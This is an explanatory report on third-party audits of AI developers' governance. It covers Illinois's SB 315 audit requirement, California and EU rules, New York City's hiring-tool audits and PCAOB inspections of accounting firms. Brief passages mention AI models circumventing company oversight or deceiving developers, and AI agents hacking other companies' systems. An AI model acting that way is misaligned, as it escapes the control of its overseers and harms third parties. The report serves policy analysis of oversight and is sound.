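# Third-party audits of AI governance: what they examine, how often, and what their reports can disclose

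## What a third-party audit of AI governance is

In a third-party audit, an independent outsider examines an organization against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. For example, an accounting firm checks a company's books for its shareholders. An audit of AI governance applies the same idea to companies that build advanced AI models. The auditor checks whether such a company follows the law and its own safety procedures, and whether the people and systems meant to oversee its AI are doing that job.

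Third-party auditing of AI governance is very new. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditing as they define it did not yet exist, though outside testing of AI models gave it something to build on. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for completing the audits. Krywko noted in September, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit.

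### The parties, and what outsiders cannot see

The auditee is the organisation being examined, and the auditor is the outsider, or "third party", who examines it. The people who rely on the report are customers deciding whether to build on a model, investors, insurers, regulators, and members of the public who bear some of the risk without having bought anything.

People in this last group cannot check for themselves, mainly because the evidence is in the company's internal records. These cover whether staff ran a safety test before a release, what they found, and who overruled whom in the meeting afterwards. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators have only the access of an ordinary user. A company could publish more, but details of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon would also help the person trying to make one, and much of the rest takes a specialist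 to interpret.

A company's own word that its model is safe is weak evidence, because the staff who make that judgment work for a firm that wants to release the model. The tobacco industry is the standard example of the danger in relying on a company's word. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, quoted in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), notes that companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available, and concludes that "transparency alone is insufficient." California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) grew out of that report. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them because they hold much of the technical expertise, but it gives government bodies powers to verify their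 claims.

There is also an information gap within the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) observes that the people who carry out safety procedures know things that senior managers, directors and most other employees do not. Employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they never raised with their bosses. A board may therefore learn as much from an audit as a regulator does.

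Readers who cannot judge a company themselves still have to decide whether to trust its auditor, though, and the White House accord behind the December pledges gives them little help. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai heads a firm that sells such assessments and would presumably gain from stricter rules.

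### Frameworks, controls, assurance and materiality

Auditors usually measure an AI developer against its safety framework, the company's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its AI models. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the typical procedure under these frameworks. Company staff first test whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a chemical or biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, checks how well they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

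A control is a specific policy, step or technical measure meant to reduce a risk. If a company promises to test every model before release, the matching control might be a release system that stays locked until two named people have signed the test report. Auditors like controls because they leave evidence that can be checked. Auditors also distinguish a control's design from its operating effectiveness, which means whether it worked in practice throughout the period the audit covers. A sensible sign-off rule that staff skip whenever a deadline is close has a good design but poor operating effectiveness.

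An auditor provides assurance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance and controls are effective. The assurance level is how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves, given the access, time and assumptions behind it. An auditor who spent three weeks reading documents the company selected has less evidence than one who spent a year interviewing staff and pulling logs, so their conclusion deserves less confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of assurance levels for AI. An auditor can conclude with a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are bad.

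A finding is material if it could change what a reasonable reader of the report would conclude or do. Suppose an auditor checks 40 release sign-offs and finds two faults. In one, a manager signed on time but wrote the wrong date. In the other, the company released an untested model. Each fault is one case in 40, or 2.5%, so they count equally in a simple tally, but only the untested model is likely to change a customer's mind about the company.

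### What "governance processes" covers

An audit can follow a model from development through release and use. In risk assessments during development, staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, test for some of them, and record how likely and how bad they think each one is. Somebody then decides whether to release the model. An auditor checks who had the authority to decide, what evidence they had seen, and whether anyone involved could have said no. Evidence for this can come from release checklists, decision records and logs of concerns that staff raised with senior managers. Once the model is in use, incident handling involves noticing when something goes wrong, investigating it, fixing the fault and telling whoever is owed an explanation.

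Much of the risk comes from the models that companies use internally. Companies increasingly use these models as agents, which carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. These internal systems can have broader permissions than any product on sale, and outsiders may not know they exist. An auditor would ask who monitors the agents, whether the monitoring covers all of them, and what happens when it raises an alarm. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that the checks outsiders were then making largely did not cover the risks of using models internally before release.

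Securing model weights is another such process. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. A company with a well-defended public service can still have badly defended training systems, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine more than the product. They report that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

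Whistleblower channels let employees report a concern without going through the manager who caused it. They also matter to the audit, because employees are best placed to notice when a company misleads its auditor. The board oversees all of this, and the auditor checks whether bad news reaches the directors in time for them to act, and whether they do.

### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor can review a safety framework for compliance or for adequacy. A compliance review checks whether the company does what its framework or the law says. An adequacy review checks whether the framework would limit the risk enough if the company followed it.

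A hypothetical developer promises in its short framework that staff will test whether each model can help make biological weapons, that a safety committee will discuss the results before release, and that the committee may consider a delay if it finds the risk "severe". The company releases six models in a year. The auditor finds six test reports and six sets of minutes, each dated before the relevant release, and no broken rules, so the company passes its compliance review.

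The adequacy reviewer reads the same files and asks what this process could have stopped. The test is a microbiology quiz, which may measure textbook knowledge more than the ability to help build a weapon. Nobody has defined "severe". If the committee did find a severe risk, it would only have to consider a delay, and it could do so briefly and then release the model anyway. The framework has no rules on protecting the weights. It fails the adequacy review because the company could release a dangerous model next month while fully complying with it.

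Real frameworks share some of these weaknesses. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable definition. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" even for major steps such as pausing development.

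These scores measure what companies had committed to on paper, and their actual practice may be better or worse. A young field will also look poor compared with industries that have decades of practice. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close at least some of the shortfall without waiting for better science.

The argument for limiting an audit to compliance is that an auditor can usually establish it, for example by checking whether minutes exist. To judge adequacy, the auditor has to enter unsettled debates about how dangerous a model is and how much risk is acceptable. Homewood and colleagues also expect compliance reviews to be useful in themselves. They cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and add that an outsider may catch lapses the company has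 missed.

A compliance review is only as informative as the commitments it checks. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company whose only claim is that it thought about safety before deploying a system. The public would learn almost nothing if an auditor verified that claim, so they want auditors to apply outside standards as well. A company that faces only compliance reviews can also improve its results by promising less. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification, although they did not trace this to reviews. Conversely, an excellent framework that nobody follows would pass an adequacy review of the document but fail a compliance review.

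### How an audit differs from other checks

A model evaluation tests a model, for example whether it can write working attack code or whether its filters hold against someone determined to get round them. Accurate results can still mislead readers about the company. Perhaps the evaluator tested the public chatbot but not a riskier internal version, or the company connected the model to a new tool the week after. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion that comes from treating one part as if it stood for the whole. Gomez and colleagues judge that examining the model gives the most direct signal of dangerous abilities but that the results go out of date fastest, while findings about governance last longer because decision rights and reporting lines change less often.

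Internal audit is a function within the company that reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. It dates to the 1930s and is standard in listed companies and banks. Internal auditors should have unrestricted access to the company's information, which few outsiders get, and the company may hire outside specialists to do part of the work. But they answer to the company's board, so a sceptical customer has little reason to take their word. Many AI developers have yet to commit to internal audit. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, and seven got zero for internal audit involvement.

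Certification confirms that an organisation meets a fixed standard written for many organisations. Anthropic, for example, holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard. SOC 2, which AI companies often list beside such certificates, is strictly an accountant's report on a service provider's controls. Both help customers understand how a company protects data, but neither was designed to settle whether the company should have released a particular model. Desai warns that customers may read a favorable report with a narrow scope as an endorsement of the whole system.

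A government inspector acts for the state and can usually demand records and start a process that ends in penalties, whereas a private auditor normally works under a contract and can only report. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep pace with the technology, and that spreading oversight across institutions makes politically motivated investigations less likely. They concede that a purely private system would be inadequate, because someone has to set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones. US states have begun to build this arrangement. CIO Dive reported that California's governor had signed a bill creating a state registry for AI auditors, and Illinois has passed a law that will require outside audits of large developers.

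### Two definitions, and much loose usage

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep and secure access to non-public information. By "frontier" they mean general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. The standards include the law, the company's own policies and industry best practice, even if it hasn't been formally written down, so the audit goes well beyond compliance. Homewood and colleagues describe a narrower compliance review, in which an independent outsider assesses whether a frontier AI company adheres to its own safety framework. They focus on reviews that companies commission voluntarily, and leave it to others to assess whether the framework is adequate.

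Sources use "audit", "review" and "assessment" inconsistently. Homewood and colleagues say "review" because they think "audit" suggests legal duties, a more formal process and more assurance. The Frontier Model Forum covers "third-party assessments" of models and explicitly excludes wider AI auditing and checks of regulatory compliance. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls the same plan "independent audits" in its headline and "third-party reviews" in its summary. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens AI auditors to financial accounting firms, although AI auditors lack the settled standards those firms have. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, once said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless count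 its review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest level of their scale, though they acknowledge that some other professions would not call work at that level an audit.

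## What laws and company pledges require

Illinois is so far the only US state that requires AI developers to hire an independent auditor. The requirement is in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6. Most of the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, so nobody has carried out an audit under it yet.

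### The Illinois audit, step by step

The duty applies to any "large frontier developer". Such a company must have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which the Act defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a model this large has to publish some basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need an auditor.

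The company must "annually retain" an auditor starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029 and need an auditor by April 1. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. If a company hires one in March 2028 and receives the report in December, the public might not see it until January 2029. The legal duty to have a safety framework and follow it also begins on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors will have little or no past period of required compliance to review.

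The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks. A company's framework must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover the risk that a model used internally circumvents the company's oversight. Section 10 also requires the company to follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. The company must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

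The audit does not cover the Act's duty to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours (Section 15) or its protections for whistleblowers (Section 20). An auditor could therefore give a company a clean report without checking whether it had reported its incidents on time. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's note to clients by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit more broadly than the Act does, as an audit of compliance with "the Act's obligations".

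The audit is mainly a compliance review, since the law requires the company to describe its thresholds but doesn't say where to set them. The auditor must go somewhat further on controls. The report must contain a "detailed assessment" of them, including whether the company has made specific senior people responsible for compliance and given them the authority to do the job.

### Who may audit, and what they may see

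The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI audits have no settled standards yet, so much is left to the auditor's judgment. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could presumably meet this requirement by bringing in outside specialists, if it had worked with such people before.

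The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other. The company may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. An auditor therefore cannot own shares in the company or receive a bonus for a clean report. It is less clear whether an auditor may also sell the company consulting work, because the Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". The Act does not limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor. The auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, along with its procedures for managing them.

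The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. For security, it can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking, and forbid copying or removing anything. Such rules are reasonable for files that describe how to defeat a safeguard or where the weights are stored. But an auditor who can't keep a copy of the evidence will find it harder to defend a critical finding if the company disputes it months later. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct access to models, so an auditor who wants either would be wise to put it in the contract.

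### The report, and who gets to read it

The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must name the people involved, and the lead auditor signs it. It must also describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. Unless the company has redacted that part, a reader should therefore be able to tell an audit based on a few hand-picked documents from one based on months of access.

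Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If either asks for access to the report, the company may still make the same redactions, so this clause appears to give the state no right to the full text. But another provision exempts "any unredacted version" held by the agency or the attorney general from freedom-of-information requests. The legislature evidently expected that the state might sometimes obtain one, perhaps because a company volunteers it or the attorney general demands it in a lawsuit.

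The company makes the redactions, and the Act does not require the auditor to approve them. A redaction has to be necessary to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Avoiding embarrassment or a lawsuit is not a permitted reason. For each redaction, the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It has to keep the redacted information for five years, and the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

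The freedom-of-information exemption also covers the auditor's notes and working papers if they reach the state, so a journalist who suspects that a company has redacted too much will find it hard to check. The main protection is that the state could sue a company for making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, which would include a summary that described a bad audit as a good one. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

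The emergency management agency can itself impose penalties of $1,000 a day for missing or false disclosure statements, which large developers must file every year. But only the attorney general can sue a developer for skipping an audit or failing to follow its framework. The maximum penalty in such a case is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that could need an audit, and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion. Fines of this size are unlikely to deter a large developer, although a public lawsuit over a skipped audit might.

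The penalties also give companies a reason to want a mild report. A company commits a violation if it fails to follow its own framework, so an auditor who records a serious lapse gives evidence to the office that can sue over it. The company can reduce this risk honestly by following its framework, but it can also weaken the framework or look for a lenient auditor.

### Which models the threshold reaches

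In December, Anthropic's chief science officer raised a doubt about how much the Illinois law will cover. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to a forum discussion that backslashN started the next day (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), that figure includes the later stages of training. This matters because the Illinois definition also counts those stages.

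Anthropic may still be subject to the audit. Coverage depends on whether a company has trained even one model above the threshold, and Kaplan's word "most" leaves room for several. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the remark is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded the threshold, though this is an outsider's reading. Kaplan was also talking only about released models, while the Act counts models that a company has never released or has only started to train.

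The Illinois Act requires a company's framework and published risk assessments to cover only its frontier models, which limits what an auditor must examine. If Anthropic released a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, too few for it to count as a frontier model, the auditor would have no legal duty to ask who approved the release or what tests they had seen, however capable the model was. The auditor might still learn a good deal about the model, since companies often use the same security measures and safety committee for all their models.

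Three hypothetical developers, each with revenue above $500 million, show how the rule works:

| Developer | What it trained | Audit required? | Models the audit must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One model with 3 × 10^26 operations and four with 6 × 10^25 each | Yes | Only the largest |
| B | Five separate models with 9 × 10^25 each | No | None |
| C | One model with 8 × 10^25, then a further 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning on it | Yes | That model, at 1.1 × 10^26 |

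B used more computing power in total than A used on its largest model, but the Act counts each model separately. The answer might change if B's five models were successive updates of a single original, because the Act adds the computing power used for later modifications to that used for the first training run.

Outsiders can't easily check which companies the Illinois law covers. Our World in Data reported in December that about half of the notable AI models in a database kept by the research nonprofit Epoch AI have no figure for training computation, and many of those are the newest leading models. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26, more than nine times the Illinois threshold, so the law very probably covers OpenAI. For other companies, the state may have to rely on what they report. From 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure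 statement that identifies their owners and contacts. The Illinois General Assembly did not include training computation in the statement's required contents, but it let the agency decide what else to require, so the agency could ask for that figure.

A fixed threshold also covers less as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that recent advances let a developer get the same result from about a third of the computation. If so, a developer could now use 10^26 operations to match a model that once needed 3 × 10^26, and the law would not cover the new model because 10^26 is not "greater than" the threshold. But the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, so the largest models may stay above the threshold while highly capable smaller ones fall below it.

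Lawmakers could measure capability more directly, but the alternatives also have gaps. Kaplan discusses one alternative, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested that companies use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to write code and solve science problems.

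### Other states and the European Union

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two earlier state laws on frontier AI, do not require an audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls this the notable difference between them and the Illinois law, which otherwise borrows much of their content. All three laws use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Levi and colleagues note that New York's definition of a frontier model also requires more than $100 million in computing costs, and that California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while the other two states give them 72 hours.

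California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. A narrower law, SB 53, followed. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI's AI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called this a mistake.

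An audit requirement would not by itself have closed that gap, because a compliance auditor can only check existing duties. Illinois counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers other incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. But if an AI agent broke into another company's computers without physically hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer might not have to report it.

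In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. Under one of them, SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will approve and regulate "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. Developers can choose whether to be assessed. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework the first in the nation in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The bill passed the Assembly 67–6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. It changed considerably before it became law. Its stated subject in July was a new AI standards and safety commission, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), whereas the enacted law is titled "Independent verification organizations".

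The companion law, AB 1405, creates the public registry of AI auditors. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an early version, describes an enrollment process and minimum standards for audits carried out under any state statute. Registration becomes mandatory on January 1, 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. California will then have rules for auditors but won't require frontier developers to hire one. Illinois will require developers to do so a year earlier, without a registry. A company covered by both states' laws could hire a California-registered auditor for its Illinois audit, which might in time help define what Illinois's loose competence test requires.

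A federal law could replace much of the Illinois regime, but Congress has not passed one. Illinois would let a company comply with a federal law instead of the state's if the federal requirements were at least equivalent. Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires those federal requirements to include independent audits. The federal audits would have to cover incident reporting, which Illinois's own audit clause leaves out.

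The European Union relies more on outside testing of models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. That is a tenth of the Illinois figure, so the Act would cover the Claude models that fall between the two thresholds. Providers must evaluate such models and reduce the risks. The Act does not require them to use outside evaluators, but the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice promise to use qualified independent evaluators as well, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. These evaluators study what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. They are not asked to confirm that the company followed its own procedures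 all year. The EU's Digital Services Act requires something closer to that kind of check for large online platforms.

### How New York City's audit law fared

New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools since 2023. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 30% of women and 40% of men, for example, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool, but it doesn't have to stop using a tool that does badly in the audit.

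For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and the required notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some presumably used no such tool. Others may have used one but decided that the law did not apply, since it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

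In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of enforcement by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of the 17 may have an explanation, but the gap suggests that the department missed most of the cases a more careful reviewer would have followed up.

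Illinois should find its law easier to enforce in one respect, because it will apply to a handful of companies, while New York City has many thousands of employers. The agency must also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. In early 2029, anybody will be able to check which listed companies have posted an audit report. But the list will leave out any company that has privately concluded that none of its models passed 10^26 operations. As with the New York employers, outsiders will not know whether such a company is exempt or evading the law.

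### What companies have pledged

Some companies promised outside audits before any law required them. In the 2024 version of its safety framework, Anthropic said that about once a year it would commission a third party to review whether it had kept the framework's main procedural commitments. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has also committed to outside compliance reviews. Anthropic did not promise to publish the results, which makes it hard for outsiders to confirm that a review has taken place. In its published review of an Anthropic risk report, METR assessed the company's argument that the risk from its models was low, not whether the company had kept its procedural commitments.

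Anthropic has since gone further in giving outsiders access. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as how much of its research is done by AI. In October the company announced that six METR staff had received this kind of access. The embedding is therefore under way, but it is not a completed audit of the company's compliance.

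The White House accord has the most signatories but gives the least detail. The six companies that made the December pledges have until the end of the month to hire their auditors. Illinois bars auditors with a financial stake in the company and requires a published report, whereas the accord does not define independence. A company that takes its pledge seriously could still benefit from it. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the Illinois audit requirement takes effect, and an auditor hired in December 2026 would have a full year to do one.

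Pledges may also become harder to break, because from 2028 the Illinois Act will require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If a framework promises a yearly outside review and the company skips it, the attorney general can seek a penalty, even though the company made the promise voluntarily. The company could avoid this by deleting the promise first, but it would then have to publish the new version and a justification for any material change within 30 days.

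## How other industries are audited

The Illinois Act requires AI auditors to follow accepted auditing standards, which for now come from other industries. Homewood and colleagues note that outside compliance reviews are common in finance, cybersecurity and nuclear power. Each industry has had to decide how often reviewers come, who pays them and how much of their report the public sees. Many did so only after a disaster, and Brundage and colleagues argue that AI needs more foresight.

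### Public companies and their auditors

A US company listed on a stock exchange must publish yearly accounts with an outside accounting firm's opinion on whether they fairly present its finances. If the company is large enough, the firm must also give an opinion on the company's internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also send it. Controls can be weak even in a year when every figure happens to be right, so the opinion on controls is the closer parallel to an audit of AI governance.

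Fewer companies may soon need that opinion. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, proposed to require it only for the largest category of companies. The proposal would also raise the threshold for that category from $700 million of publicly traded shares to $2 billion, according to Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*. The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR’s Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* cites the SEC's estimate that about 60% of the companies now covered would become exempt.

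A public company pays its auditor, but a committee of directors does the hiring so that managers don't choose who checks their accounts. Investors can read the auditor's opinions but not the working papers behind them. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect auditors, including their working papers. Companies fund the PCAOB too, but through a levy, and they can't switch to another inspector as they can to another auditor. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) puts the levy at $306.0 million for 2026, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest.

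The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. For its *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), inspectors picked 64 of KPMG's audits: 48 because they looked risky, 12 at random, and four for a team that studies particular topics. They read only part of each file. In eight of the 64, or 12.5%, KPMG had signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The board calls this a "Part I.A" deficiency, after the part of the report that lists such cases.

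All eight came from the audits that the inspectors had picked for risk, and none of the 12 random picks had a deficiency this serious. So 12.5% is probably too high for KPMG's audits as a whole, and the PCAOB warns that its selection is not a representative sample. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's file and the company's public statements but not the company's books. The public report also leaves out the companies' names, so an investor learns that KPMG's work on the revenue of "Issuer A", an industrial company, fell short, but not which company it is.

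### Criticism that stays private for a year

The PCAOB also criticises how a firm manages the quality of its work, such as how it trains staff or makes sure they own no shares in their clients. These criticisms go into Part II of the report, which the SEC and state regulators receive but the public doesn't see at first. Under the law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7214*, they stay private permanently if the firm fixes the problem to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise, the board publishes them, and the PCAOB's *Remediation* page links to a list of the firms that failed.

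The rule gives a firm a strong reason to fix problems quickly and less reason to fight every criticism. But the process can be very slow. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues for Fourth Year* (2025) described criticisms from 2021 inspections that became public only in February 2025, partly because firms negotiate with the board over whether their fixes are good enough. Deloitte's own checks had found that 20% of its partners and principals had not reported financial holdings as its policy required, although partners and principals certify twice a year that they comply. The board had found the same problem in its three previous inspections, so a year's grace and the threat of publicity had not been enough to fix it. Deloitte said it had begun a multi-year effort to improve, including technology to spot conflicts of interest as they arise.

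When a report has no public Part II, readers also can't tell whether the inspectors found nothing or the firm fixed a serious problem in time. The public learns mostly about problems that firms failed to fix. In September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) released the withheld parts of two more reports because of such failures.

### Falling deficiency rates, and doubts about them

Inspectors found far fewer serious deficiencies in 2025 than the year before. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives these rates from reviews of 780 audits at 143 firms:

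| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the networks | 76% | 58% |

The rate for all firms had been 46% in 2023, according to the PCAOB. Rates vary widely even among large firms. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, reported 5% each for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, but 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. Audits of brokerage firms, which the board reports on separately, did much worse. Inspectors faulted 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog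 Says* (2026).

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) casts doubt on whether the auditors have improved as much as their results suggest. Had the Big Four kept improving at their recent pace, their deficiency rate for 2025 would have been between 14% and 17%, about twice the 8% the board reported. The post puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall from 2024 at 1 in 14,000. That seems to rule out luck, but the inspectors may have picked different kinds of audits or judged them more leniently, rather than the audits improving.

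The post suggests, while admitting that this is speculation, that somebody removed findings before publication. In a confidential process, a firm sees a draft of its report, has 30 days to challenge it before the board, and can then ask the SEC to review what remains. The new SEC leadership had replaced most of the board and cut its budget. The board dated the four reports as much as nine weeks apart, although it had dated all four on the same day the year before. The board's chairman told Jha's publication that the board was still working out what had produced the results. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reported that a worldwide survey of audit regulators found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024, which makes a sudden improvement across the whole profession less likely.

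The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board first published its 2022 inspection report on KPMG with more than two dozen redactions and replaced it with the full version about two months later, Brasseur (2024) reported. The board didn't say why, but the reason may have been a challenge from KPMG. The board normally has to issue a redacted version while the SEC considers a firm's appeal, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog.

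The board now wants to change what it inspects. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis argued that inspectors learn too little about a firm by reading a handful of its audits, and should examine its system of quality control directly, using individual audits to confirm how the system works. He gave the example of the cable company Adelphia, whose auditor had marked the job as high-risk and assigned a special partner to review it. The government alleged that this review had no effective control over the final result, though it would have looked like a sensible safeguard to someone who examined only the firm's procedures.

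But the law keeps criticism of quality control private for at least a year, so inspections that focus on quality control could make less information public. Logothetis said the board did not intend to move findings into less visible parts of its reports. A new standard for firms' quality control takes effect on December 15, 2026, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026).

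### Cloud services and information security

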